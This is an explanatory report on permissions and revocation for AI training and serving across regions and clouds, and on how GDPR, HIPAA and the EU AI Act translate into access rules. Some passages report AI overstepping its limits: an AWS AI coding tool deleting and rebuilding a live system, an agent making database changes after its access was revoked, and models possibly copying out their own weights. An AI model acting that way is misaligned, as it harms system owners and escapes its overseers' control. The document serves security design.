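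### Knowledge in shared weights

External checks can't remove knowledge that training has put into shared weights. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on all its internal files, including personnel records, and lets every employee use it. Bob can't open the records, and the document filter never passes them to the model, but the model may still answer his question about pay policy from what it learned in training. Arceo and Narsing state that their design doesn't cover this case.

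Filtering a model's answers isn't enough to enforce access rules. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a filter can look for patterns such as account numbers, but can't identify which training document an answer came from. Even a filter that can compare answers with the source can miss facts that the model has reworded. Liu and colleagues tested a guard that removed copied phrases from answers. It eliminated copied passages of 20 tokens, but an attacker with three queries still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3 8B.

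Differential privacy is a training method that puts a mathematical bound on how much any one record can affect the model. But if the bound for one document is ε, the basic bound for *k* related documents is *kε*, so a secret that appears in 50 documents gets a bound 50 times weaker. Bhatt and colleagues argue that adding enough noise to protect such groups would make the model too inaccurate to use.

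They propose a stricter rule for any model fine-tuned from a public one:

*A user may use the model if and only if the user may read every document used to fine-tune it.*

Suppose a company has 100 employees who can all read 1,000 documents. Twenty engineers can also read another 400, and five other employees, in personnel, can read a separate 50. A model trained on the 1,000 common documents can serve everyone, and one trained on those plus the engineers' 400 can serve only the engineers. If the company trains a model on all 1,450, nobody may use it, because no employee can read every document. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning product uses a version of this method. If the administrator doesn't name a group, it looks for the combination of users and documents that gives the most pairs of a user and a document that user may read. In this example, it would choose the model for everyone (100 × 1,000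 = 100,000 pairs) over the engineers' model (20 × 1,400 = 28,000 pairs).

Under this rule, if a model is trained on two customers' private documents, neither customer may use it, because neither may read the other's documents. A provider can still train the shared weights on material that every customer may see, and either keep each customer's private documents in a filtered store or train a separate adapter on them. Adapters cost much less than a full model for each customer, and a fixed rule can load the right one based on the customer's login. If a customer leaves, the provider can delete their adapter, whereas removing their documents from shared weights could require retraining the model.

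## Whether permissions can be kept consistent across regions

When a customer leaves, the provider has to delete the customer's adapter in every region that serves the model, and every region has to start refusing the customer's login. If one central authority decides every request, the provider has only one set of rules to change, but a region that loses its connection to the centre can't approve anything. If each region decides for itself, it keeps working when the connection fails, but it may admit someone already removed elsewhere.

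### How AI work spreads

Developers can divide a training run among several data centres when no single site has enough power or processors. Each site then stores a working copy of the weights, some or all of the training data and often saved checkpoints, and it runs worker programs that have their own service accounts. The workers exchange updates with other sites, so each site needs identities that the others accept.

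In cross-region serving, a router sends each request to a region with spare capacity. Every region needs the approved weights and a service account that can read them, and the router needs an identity that every region trusts. A customer's prompt, and any cache entry made from it, may end up in a region the customer didn't choose, which is a problem if the data has to stay in one territory.

Other organisations use several clouds, as Anthropic does with Claude. Each cloud has its own accounts and roles, so the same job has a different identity in each. Each also holds its own copies of the data or weights, and sometimes a key for reaching the other clouds.

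The fine-tuning pipeline described earlier needed five service accounts and 12 permissions. In three regions on each of two clouds, it needs 30 accounts and 72 permissions, not counting those for moving files between regions. An administrator has to make changes in six places to withdraw one stage's access.

Keeping everything in one region would be simpler but riskier. Haranas (2026) reports in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* that drone strikes damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, forcing customers to move their workloads elsewhere. AWS can't restore data held only in its Bahrain region, according to *AWS* (2026), an outages.live page that collects status notices.

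### How a job proves its identity in another cloud

The simplest way to let a job in one cloud read files in another is to give it a permanent key, but anyone who copies the key gets the same access. Workload identity replaces the key with short-lived credentials that a program gets by proving what it is. SPIFFE is a standard for this, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Suppose a training job on AWS needs a dataset in Google's cloud. Based on SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, the process would be roughly this:

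1. An administrator registers the job with a SPIRE server. The entry gives the identity "spiffe://us-east.example/training" to any program that runs under the service account "trainer" in the "training" namespace.
2. Each machine runs a SPIRE agent, which is ordinary software and not an AI agent. It sends the server an identity document from AWS, and the server asks AWS to confirm it.
3. The server sends the agent the entries for that machine and signs a certificate for each. The agent stores the certificates.
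4. The job asks the agent for its identity, without sending a password. The agent asks the operating system which program is calling, asks Kubernetes which account the program runs under, and compares the answers with the entries.
5. They match, so the agent gives the job its certificate. For use in another cloud, the job can ask for a signed token instead. By default, certificates last an hour and tokens five minutes, according to SecureW2's *Workload Identity*.
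6. The job sends the token to Google's cloud, where an administrator has already registered the SPIRE server as a trusted issuer. Google checks the signature and returns a temporary credential of its own. Identra's *What is SPIFFE?* describes the same exchange for AWS and Azure.
7. Google's storage service checks whether the role attached to that credential may read the dataset.

If both sides run SPIFFE, they can skip the exchange and use federation, in which each side gives the other its public keys so that programs can check each other's certificates directly. SPIFFE's general guidance is to put different data centres or cloud regions in separate trust domains, each with its own root keys. Someone who steals one region's signing key can then forge identities only from that region, although other regions that trust it will accept the forgeries.

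According to *AI Identity* (2026), the company Block runs SPIFFE with OAuth in production, so the approach works outside demonstrations. But SPIFFE only establishes who is asking. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) points out that permissions need a separate system, such as a policy engine. Two clouds can therefore recognise the same job identity and still grant it different read permissions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) adds that step 2 works only where the organisation knows and controls the infrastructure. That is true of a company's training cluster but often not of the outside services where its agents may run.

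### When a distant copy of the rules is out of date

To keep permissions consistent across regions, a company can store them all in one database and copy it to every region. But the copies take time to update, so someone in one region may rely on an old rule before the change arrives there. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres et al., 2019) describes how Google handles this problem in the system that checks permissions for services such as Drive and YouTube. The system holds more than two trillion relationship-based permissions and copies them to more than 30 locations.

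Pang and colleagues call the danger the "new enemy" problem. In an AI company, it could happen like this:

1. At 12:00:00, Alice removes Bob from the readers of a project.
2. At 12:00:03, Charlie, who knows that Bob has gone, saves a new checkpoint to the project.
3. At 12:00:05, Bob asks for the checkpoint in Singapore, where the copy of the rules dates from 11:59:58. It still lists Bob as a reader, so the server gives him a file that didn't exist when he had access.

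Zanzibar prevents this with a consistency token, which Google calls a zookie. When Charlie saves the checkpoint, the storage service asks Zanzibar whether he may do so. Zanzibar checks this against the latest rules and returns a token that contains the time, and the storage service saves the token with the file. When Bob asks for the file, the storage service sends the token along with his request. Zanzibar then applies this condition:

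*Use a copy of the rules only if it is at least as recent as the file's token.*

The Singapore copy is too old, so the server has to fetch newer rules, which show that Alice removed Bob. The method depends on Google's Spanner database, which gives all changes timestamps in the order they happened, even when they happened on different continents.

Keeping permissions consistent slows checks mostly for files that have just changed. Zanzibar's copies update about every eight seconds, so Pang and colleagues separate requests by whether the token is more or less than ten seconds old. Requests with older tokens can usually use the local copy. In one week of measurements, half of these checks took no more than about 3 milliseconds, and 95% took no more than about 11, even at the slowest times. Requests with newer tokens often need a trip to another region, but they make up only about one in 100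 requests. If each trip takes 100 milliseconds, they add about one millisecond to the average check.

The token protects new content more than old. Bob can still open last week's checkpoint in Singapore until the local copy of the permissions catches up, because that file's token is a week old. A service can prevent this by sending the token from Alice's change with later requests, but that adds another long network trip. Zanzibar also can't establish the order of changes in permission systems it doesn't run, so it wouldn't help a company whose rules are spread over three clouds.

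Some permissions also limit quantity. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) considers purchasing agents that may try to buy the last permitted item at the same moment. To prevent more than one purchase from succeeding, the system has to check the remaining quantity and reserve the item in one indivisible step. Two regions can't coordinate that step while the link between them is down. The system could divide the allowance in advance, for example by giving each of three regions 100 of a tenant's 300 GPU-hours, but one region might then refuse work while another has hours to spare.

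### The revocation window

Zanzibar checks permissions when someone asks for access, but many systems hand out credentials that keep working for a set time. The revocation window is the longest time for which access can still work after someone withdraws it:

*revocation window = propagation delay + credential lifetime + lifetime of cached decisions.*

Suppose these are 30 seconds, 60 minutes and 5 minutes. An administrator withdraws a job's access, but the news takes 30 seconds to reach the region that issues its credentials. Just before it arrives, the region issues a new credential that lasts 60 minutes. Just before that expires, a gateway uses it to approve a request and remembers the approval for five more minutes. The window is

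*0.5 + 60 + 5 = 65.5 minutes.*

If the job can exchange a five-minute SPIFFE token for a one-hour cloud credential, the window in which revoked access still works grows to 70.5 minutes. A gateway can remove the last five minutes by discarding its stored approvals when the credential expires.

The obvious remedy is to shorten the credential's lifetime, but programs then depend more on the service that renews it. Suppose 10,000 programs each renew halfway through the lifetime and stop working when their credential expires:

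| Credential lifetime | Revocation window | Renewals per hour | First programs stop, if renewal fails | All programs stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 245.5 minutes | 5,000 | after 2 hours | after 4 hours |
| 60 minutes | 65.5 minutes | 20,000 | after 30 minutes | after 60 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 20.5 minutes | 80,000 | after 7.5 minutes | after 15 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 240,000 | after 2.5 minutes | after 5 minutes |

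If credentials last five minutes, a five-minute outage of the renewal service stops every system that relies on them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a short-lived credential may also expire during a task.

A gateway could instead check with a central service, on every request, that the credential is still valid. The extra delay is acceptable in most cases, according to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026). But every request would then depend on the connection to the central service, not just every renewal.

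Minutes may also be the wrong unit for limiting an AI agent's access, since an agent making 100 requests per second can make 393,000 in 65.5 minutes. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes credentials that expire after a set number of uses. A credential limited to 50 uses allows at most 50 requests after it is withdrawn, however fast the agent works. In a simulation, the use limit allowed 50 unauthorised requests and a time limit allowed 6,000, but both numbers follow directly from the settings. The use limit also applies to each credential separately, so an agent with ten credentials could make 500 requests. An agent making 100 requests per second would also have to renew its credential twice a second, so a lost connection would stop it within half a second.

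The 30 seconds in the formula applies only if notice of the withdrawal arrives. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested a case where it got only part of the way. They set up eight gateways in front of a file store and a database, with two relay servers that each passed withdrawals to four gateways. Then they blocked the path from one relay to its gateways. That relay still received the withdrawal, stored it and reported success, but its four gateways handled 112 of the 225 calls and allowed all of them.

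The share of about one half only reflects how the researchers divided the calls, so it doesn't predict how often withdrawals fail. Every report up to the relay looked normal, which is the more useful finding. In another test, an AI agent chose its own next steps after the withdrawal. With one relay's path blocked, the gateways allowed 344 calls, which made 145 changes to files and databases. When the withdrawal reached every gateway, they refused all 31 later calls. Liu and colleagues would consider a withdrawal complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and a separate check of the files and databases has found no forbidden changes for a set period. A gateway that never receives the withdrawal can't confirm it, so credentials still need an expiry date.

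Withdrawing a permission also can't undo a read that has finished. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* makes this point about information that has reached its recipient, and it applies to model weights too. If an administrator withdraws a serving engine's permission to read the weights, the engine still has them in memory and can keep answering requests until someone stops it. To remove a model from a region, the operator has to stop the engines and delete the copies in addition to withdrawing permission.

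### What two outages show

In October 2025, an out-of-date check led to an outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that several programs update the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. One program checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but then ran so slowly that another program installed an even newer list first. The slow program overwrote that list with its old one. A clean-up process then deleted the old list, which left the database with no addresses.

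The service that issues temporary credentials in Northern Virginia had errors for 88 minutes that night and for another 88 minutes the next morning. If errors like these had blocked every renewal, only the four-hour credentials in the table above would have kept all the programs running.

For about an hour and a half, customers in every region were also unable to query Redshift, a service for analysing large datasets, with AWS's ordinary user credentials. The cause was a defect that made Redshift look up their groups in Northern Virginia. People with accounts defined inside Redshift could still run queries. This is good evidence for regional authority, but it also shows that a system can look regional and still depend on the centre.

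Expired credentials slowed the recovery. Some Redshift machines in Northern Virginia couldn't renew theirs, so an automated process tried to replace the machines, but AWS couldn't start new ones at the time. AWS finished restoring the affected Redshift clusters more than 25 hours after it repaired the database's addresses. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout.

Google's outage of June 12, 2025 is evidence against relying on regional checks alone. Service Control, which checks policies and quotas for requests to Google's cloud, ran separately in each region and read from a regional database. According to Google's report, which Willison (2025) quotes, a policy change with blank fields reached all these databases within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region when it read the blank fields. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, found that Google's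 control systems could no longer authorise any requests. GitLab's *Incident Review* reports that its web hosting service went down completely because it depended on Google's storage. As in the AWS outage, the failure didn't directly affect existing computing resources, according to BTW Media.

Checking permissions within each region protects against a broken link between regions, but not against a faulty rule that reaches all of them. Google introduced the new code one region at a time but sent the policy data to every region at once. Security teams, however, want rules to spread quickly, because a revoked permission keeps working in each region until the change arrives there.

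A company could send withdrawals of access everywhere immediately and introduce other rule changes region by region, but it would still need to limit how many withdrawals can happen at once. In February 2026, a clean-up job at the network company Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything, and withdrew about 1,100 customers' address ranges before engineers stopped it. The outage lasted six hours, according to Haranas. A faulty script could withdraw thousands of people's access in the same way that this job removed network routes.

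### What a region may do on its own

If a region can renew credentials by itself, the propagation delay during a broken link becomes the length of the break. A three-hour break makes the revocation window 245 minutes in the earlier example, and a break of a week makes it more than a week. A company can limit this with a grace period:

*While the link is down, a region may renew a credential if and only if the credential was valid when the link failed, the grace period hasn't ended, and the permission isn't on a list of sensitive actions.*

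With a two-hour grace period, the window is at most 120 + 60 + 5 = 185 minutes, and the region can keep working through a disruption as long as either of the AWS disruptions. The serving engine could keep reading its approved model, but nobody could export weights or create new roles until the link returned. This seems a better default than either extreme, since a few hours of outdated access to an approved model usually matter less than outdated permission to copy it elsewhere.

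Regional authority also requires regional administrators. If six regions have four each, 24 people can grant access instead of four, though each in only one region. The central authority can reduce the risk by setting the widest role that a regional administrator may grant.

According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, an AI coding tool at AWS deleted and rebuilt a working system in December 2025, causing a 13-hour interruption. The tool had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon denies that AI was the cause and blames a misconfigured role. Either way, someone had more access than the job required. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and the damage might have been far greater if the role had applied in all of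 them. Amazon has since required a colleague's review for access to live systems.

Administrators also need a way in when the normal permission system fails, so a company keeps a powerful emergency account, often called "break-glass" access. During the October 2025 outage, customers got errors when they tried to sign in to the management console outside Northern Virginia with their root credential, the most powerful login an AWS account has. AWS's support site had moved to another region, but it also locked out legitimate customers because a system that supplied account information returned invalid data. Sign-in trouble recurred on November 15, 2026, when AWS reported problems with its central login service, also in connection with Northern Virginia.

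Emergency access therefore has to work without the service it replaces. Each region needs a login that it can check with its own stored keys, and the company should test it with the central service disconnected. Google's engineers had something similar, a switch that turned off the faulty policy check. They found the cause within ten minutes and had rolled out the bypass in about 40 minutes, according to BTW Media. But skipping a permission check can also let in people it would have refused, so the switch's designers have to decide in advance which requests it may let through.

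The centre can't withdraw an emergency account that works offline, or any other regional credential, while the link is down. Two local people should therefore have to approve the account's use, and each login should expire within hours. The region can store the log and send it to the centre when the link returns. The account needs to be able to restart services and repair permissions, but it rarely needs to read model weights or customers' data.

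## How legal duties become access rules

If someone uses a region's emergency account to open patients' records, the hospital that owns the records may have to justify the access to a regulator, who will start from laws that don't mention namespaces or service accounts. European law, for example, limits personal data to what is "necessary" for a purpose, but a storage system can't test for necessity. Someone has to translate "necessary" into a condition that a program can check, grant a permission that depends on that condition, and keep a log that shows an outsider what happened.

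### European data protection law

*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A company that handles the data on the controller's behalf, such as the operator of a rented cluster, is a processor.

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation must limit personal data to what its purpose requires (data minimisation), keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary, and protect it against unauthorised use. The controller must also be able to demonstrate compliance, so a hospital with narrow permissions but no record of them could still be in breach.

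Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design and by default, comes closest to stating the principle of least privilege. By default, an organisation may process only the personal data that each specific purpose requires. This rule covers the data's "accessibility" as well as its amount and storage period. A dataset that every engineer can open by default probably breaches the rule, even if no engineer ever opens it.

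Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, and organisations may take cost into account. Its examples include encryption, regular testing and pseudonymisation (replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes). Controllers and processors must also ensure that people with access to the data use it only on the controller's instructions. If a cluster administrator browses a customer's dataset out of curiosity, the access is improper even though the login is valid.

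All three articles still apply in late 2026, but the EU is considering changes to the GDPR. The Council, which represents the member governments, agreed on its position on October 21. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to a summary by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin (*Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026). The Council would add safeguards to a proposed exception for using sensitive data to develop AI (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, 2026).

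The Council also wants to clarify when coded data still counts as personal. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), such data could be personal for the controller and its processors but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A hospital that codes its records before sending them to a rented cluster would still have to follow the GDPR there, because the cluster's operator is its processor.

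### US health rules

The main US health privacy rules, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), bind most hospitals and health insurers, and the contractors that handle patient information for them. HIPAA's minimum necessary standard requires them to make reasonable efforts to use or share only the patient information needed for a given purpose. The standard doesn't apply when one provider sends records to another to treat a patient, but it would normally apply to training a model on old records.

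HIPAA's Privacy Rule includes a requirement very like role-based access control. A hospital must identify which staff members or groups of staff need patient information, which categories they need, and under what conditions.

On the technical side, the Security Rule requires electronic systems to admit only authorised people and software, give each user a unique identity, provide for emergency access, and record activity so that someone can examine it. Encryption is "addressable", meaning that a hospital can decide against it if it documents why encryption isn't reasonable and adopts a reasonable alternative where one exists.

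The Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025 that would remove most of these "addressable" choices and generally require encryption, multi-factor authentication and network segmentation. The duties described here come from the older rule, so a US hospital should check whether the proposal has taken effect, and in what form.

### The EU AI Act after the 2026 delay

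Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires appropriate cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. Developers must protect these systems against people who try to change a model's behaviour by tampering with its training data, and will therefore need to control who can write to that data.

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed it and most other duties for high-risk systems. The new date is December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act classifies by their use, such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the duties because technical standards and national arrangements for enforcing the Act were late, according to the preamble to the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European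 Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

The amendment also lets some developers meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by following the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Developers of medical devices can't do this because that law excludes their products.

A new Article 4a, which the delay doesn't affect, sets a stricter access rule. It lets organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in AI when other data isn't sufficient. Only authorised people may have access, and the organisation must document that access. It must also keep the data from other parties and delete it when the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The article doesn't specify whether a cluster's operator counts as another party. If it does, an organisation could hardly use a shared cluster whose administrators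 can read the data.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties under this article, including securing the model and the machines that hold it. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's preamble, lists model theft as a threat and mentions physical and digital access controls.

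New models have had to comply with Article 55 since August 2, 2025, and older ones have until August 2, 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, a date the omnibus left unchanged, ComplexDiscovery (2026) reported.

### Appendix 4 of the EU code of practice

Article 55 doesn't specify which protections are adequate. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, sets out protections in Appendix 4. The code is voluntary, and companies can comply with the Act in other ways. According to CSET, companies that sign get a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume that following the code satisfies the Act. In 2025, OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic expressed support for the code, while Meta said it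 wouldn't sign.

The chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Its drafters had 5 to 15 companies in mind, but warned that hundreds of models might meet the computing threshold within a few years. A model is exempt from the security measures if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download. For other models, the measures apply until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

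Each company decides which attackers its security measures should stop, but it must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a government, and any other attackers it expects. The code therefore doesn't set a fixed level such as RAND's level 3, though a company must tell the AI Office how closely its measures match relevant guidance, such as RAND's report.

For unreleased weights, Appendix 4 includes these measures:

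- The company keeps a secure registry of every device and location where it stores the weights.
- It controls access on all those devices, and an alert goes off if someone copies the weights to a device it doesn't manage.
- It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, keeps the keys in a dedicated security chip, and decrypts the weights only for legitimate use and only into temporary memory.
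- It uses confidential computing "as appropriate".
- It authorises only the people and software that need access, enforces this with multi-factor authentication, and checks the authorisations at least every six months.
- It limits how many people can reach the weights without going through a restricted interface, such as one that caps the rate of output.

The registry is the simplest of these measures but may be the most useful, because a company can't protect a copy it has forgotten about. It would have to cover backups and abandoned checkpoints in every region, as well as the models in service.

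Six months is a long time between checks because people who change jobs may keep access they no longer need until the next one. Suppose 60 people are authorised and 2% move to other work each month. If only the check removes their access, about seven people will have outdated access just before each check, and between three and four on average. A company could prevent most of this by having the personnel system withdraw access when someone changes jobs.

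Appendix 4 also counts the model itself as a possible insider. Companies must isolate models to prevent them from copying out their own weights, and must check training data for signs of tampering. For human insiders, the measures include background checks and periodic integrity tests. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same goal, but it must justify the change in its report to the AI Office.

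### A hospital in a shared cluster

Suppose a hospital in the EU wants a model to draft discharge summaries. It plans to fine-tune an existing model on its own records, in a cluster that it shares with other hospitals. The hospital has records on 400,000 patients, each with 60 fields, and the task needs 12 fields from 50,000 of those patients:

*share needed = (50,000 × 12) / (400,000 × 60) = 2.5%.*

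If the training account could read the whole record system, it would have access to 40 times as much data as it needs, but counting its permissions would not reveal the excess.

The hospital could proceed as follows:

1. The project's leader writes down the purpose. A doctor and the hospital's data protection officer agree on the 12 fields, the patients, the people and programs involved, and an end date. The decision gets an approval number.
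2. A program inside the hospital copies the approved fields, replaces patient numbers with codes, and sends the encrypted result to the cluster. The list that links codes to patients stays in the hospital.
3. An administrator creates a namespace for the project, with a training account that can read the prepared data and write checkpoints. Two named engineers may open individual records, but only to complete a registered task.
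4. The storage system checks each request against a rule:

*Principal p may read file f at time t if and only if a current approval names both p and f, t is before its end date, and p, if a person, has an open task that uses f.*

5. It logs the requester, file, time, decision and approval number, along with the task if there is one.
6. When the approval ends, the permissions expire. The hospital deletes the prepared data and any checkpoints it no longer needs.

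This table connects the steps to the law. The HIPAA rows show what a US hospital would need for the same project, and the last row applies only if the EU hospital tests the model for ethnic bias.

| Legal duty | Condition | Permission | Log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 5, data minimisation | The field and the patient are on the approved list | The copying program may read 12 fields for 50,000 patients | Fields and number of patients copied, with the approval number |
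| GDPR Article 5, storage limits | The end date hasn't passed | All project permissions expire on that date | Expiry and deletion records |
| GDPR Article 25, protection by default | The approval names the person or program | New accounts start with no access | A daily list of permissions, and refused requests |
| GDPR Article 32, security | The hospital has instructed the operator's staff to act | Operator staff get a decryption key only with a hospital ticket | Each release of a key, and results of regular tests |
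| HIPAA, minimum necessary | The person's job requires this category of information | Engineers may open records only for registered tasks | The reason for the role, and each record opened |
| HIPAA, access and audit controls | The requester has a unique identity | Nobody may use a shared login | User, time and file, and the reviewer's findings |
| AI Act Article 4a, bias testing | No other data would work, and the analyst has authorisation | Two analysts may read patients' ethnicity until they finish | The reasons, each access, and the deletion |

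Nearly all the legal judgement is in the first step, when the doctor and the data protection officer approve the list of fields. If they approve 40 fields when 12 would do, every later check will enforce the wrong list. Even 12 fields may expose unnecessary information, because one of them is probably the doctor's free-text notes, which may name relatives or describe illnesses unrelated to the discharge.

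The fine-tuned weights need protection too. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. Unless the hospital can show that its model is anonymous, it should restrict access to the checkpoints about as strictly as access to the records. It should also limit who can use the finished model.

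Whether Article 15 will apply depends on what the hospital builds. A tool that only drafts text for a doctor to check may fall outside the high-risk category. If the tool counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, the hospital or its supplier has until August 2028 to comply.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor can compare three sets: the access that the hospital approved (A), the access its systems grant (G), and the access that people and programs use (U). The differences between them point to different faults:

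- *G \ A*, access granted without approval, is a breach of the hospital's own rule, even if nobody has used it.
- *G \ U*, access granted but never used, may be excess privilege.
- *U \ G*, access used but not granted, means that someone got around the controls or that one of the records is wrong.

Checking a sample of log entries, a common alternative, is a poor way to find rare misuse. Suppose the engineers open records 2,000 times, five of them improperly. An auditor who checks 50 entries at random has about an 88% chance of missing all five. A program can compare all 2,000 entries with the list of registered tasks and flag any without a match. It won't catch an engineer who registers a false task, so a person still has to review some of the tasks.

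The hospital also needs logs from more than one system. The Kubernetes log can show that someone started a training job, but only the storage log shows what the job read. That log may have just one entry for a file containing 50,000 patients' records, so the hospital must also keep a list of the patients in each file to be able to tell a patient who has used their record. Cluster administrators shouldn't be able to edit any of these logs, since the logs are meant to check their activity too.

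### Least privilege or paperwork

People disagree about whether legal duties narrow access or just produce documents. Those who think they narrow access can point to regulators that have fined hospitals for granting more access than staff needed. In 2018, Portugal's data protection authority fined the Barreiro Montijo hospital centre €400,000. The hospital had 985 active accounts with doctor-level access but only 296 doctors, so about 70% were surplus. The authority based the fine on data minimisation as well as security, and it didn't need to show that anyone had misused the surplus accounts.

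Dozens of employees at the Haga Hospital in The Hague looked at a well-known patient's file without good reason. The Dutch regulator fined the hospital €460,000 in 2019 for not checking its access logs regularly enough and not requiring two-factor login. A court later reduced the fine to €350,000. In the United States, Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital paid $240,000 in 2023 to settle an investigation into 23 security guards who had used their logins to read patients' records without a work reason.

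Sceptics can cite Memorial Healthcare System, a Florida hospital group that had written policies on access but didn't regularly review system activity. It had identified this problem several times in its own risk analyses but hadn't fixed it. Someone used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office every day for a year, which exposed the records of about 80,000 people. The group paid $5.5 million over the case in 2017.

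Sceptics also point to the wording of the law. Article 32 requires "appropriate" measures, and the EU code calls for confidential computing only "as appropriate". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55. Under the code, a company also sets its own security goal and reports whether it has met it. The AI Office sees the full report, but CSET complains that companies need to publish summaries only in limited circumstances, so outsiders can seldom compare the goal with the result.

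In December 2020, the Swedish regulator fined seven of the eight healthcare providers it had examined, mainly because they hadn't properly analysed what access their staff needed before granting it. A provider that hasn't done this analysis has no basis for limiting access, so the analysis is part of the control, although a sceptic could call these fines for a missing document.

The fines show that excessive access can break the law even when no data is stolen. They don't show how much the law restricts access in general, because regulators mostly publish cases in which something went wrong. A hospital that removed 689 surplus accounts on its own wouldn't appear among them. The cases all concern staff and patient records, not training clusters, where one service account can read far more files than an employee could.

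Mapping duties to permissions seems most likely to produce least privilege when the approval controls the permission, as in the hospital's storage rule. Access then ends when the approval expires. If an administrator instead reads the approval and sets the permission by hand, the permission can stop matching the approval, as happened at Memorial, while the paperwork still looks complete. A regulator could easily test for this by asking for *G \ A* and *G \ U* on a date it chooses, instead of asking for the policy.

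## Whether location or ownership should decide access

The hospital's storage rule checks whether an approval names the person asking for a file. It doesn't check which country that person is in or who owns the company that employs them, and either fact can make an approved read illegal. Some laws set conditions on where data and chips are, and others on who controls the people and companies that can access them. The difference matters whenever an engineer in one country logs in to a machine in another, or a foreign group buys a local customer.

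### What location can guarantee

Data residency is a requirement to store or process data in a given territory. For example, since 2018 India's central bank has required payment companies to store Indian payment data only in India. They may process a payment abroad but must delete the foreign copy within a day.

The argument for location is partly about force. Police can seize only the machines they can reach, and a court has the most power over an operator in its own country. Location is also easy to check. A program can look up a machine's region before sending it a request, and an auditor can visit the building. A company's owners may change overnight, but its data centre stays where it is. For a serving system, the rule can be very short:

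*Send a tenant's request to region g if and only if g is on the tenant's list of permitted regions.*

AI providers offer customers several levels of control over where their data is processed and stored. Microsoft's Azure has let customers restrict prompt processing to one region or to a larger zone such as the EU, or allow it anywhere while keeping stored data in a chosen territory. Amazon's Bedrock can send overflow traffic to other regions in the same part of the world, so a machine in Stockholm may answer a prompt sent to Frankfurt. This would suit a customer whose data must stay in the EU, but not a German agency whose data must stay in Germany. When OpenAI introduced European data residency in February 2025, it offered business users of ChatGPT only storage of their conversations in Europe, while API customers could also have their requests processed there.

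Logs and support access are harder to confine to a region. A provider may keep prompts for weeks to look for abuse, and a promise about where prompts are processed doesn't necessarily cover those copies. In February 2025 Microsoft finished its EU Data Boundary, which keeps most European customers' cloud data in Europe. It made exceptions for some security work, and staff elsewhere could still log in to fix faults. Microsoft acknowledges in its documentation that European privacy law counts such a login as a transfer, even though the data stays on machines in Europe. A customer who wants residency to cover staff access therefore also needs a condition on where the person logging in is located.

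### Why a local server may not be enough

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The sender needs a legal basis, such as an official finding that the destination protects data adequately, or standard contract clauses. Guidelines that the European Data Protection Board finalised in 2023 set three conditions for a transfer: the GDPR applies to the sender's processing, the sender discloses the data or makes it available to another organisation, and that organisation is in a country outside the area. Letting someone view a file on a screen counts as making it available. If a hospital stores a record in Frankfurt and lets a support company in India open it, that is a transfer, but it isn't one if the hospital's own doctor opens the record on a business trip to India, because no other organisation receives the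 data.

Ireland's data protection regulator applied this reasoning when it fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025. Most of the fine was for letting staff in China remotely open European users' data, which TikTok said it stored outside China. The company hadn't shown that the data had protection equivalent to the EU's when staff read it from there. TikTok appealed.

Governments can also reach data through the company that holds it. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to US jurisdiction that receives a warrant or another valid legal order must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Microsoft had refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland and won in an appeals court in 2016, but the Act made that case moot. In June 2025, a French Senate committee asked a Microsoft France executive whether he could guarantee that US authorities would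 never get French citizens' data without France's consent. He said under oath that he couldn't, but added that it had never happened.

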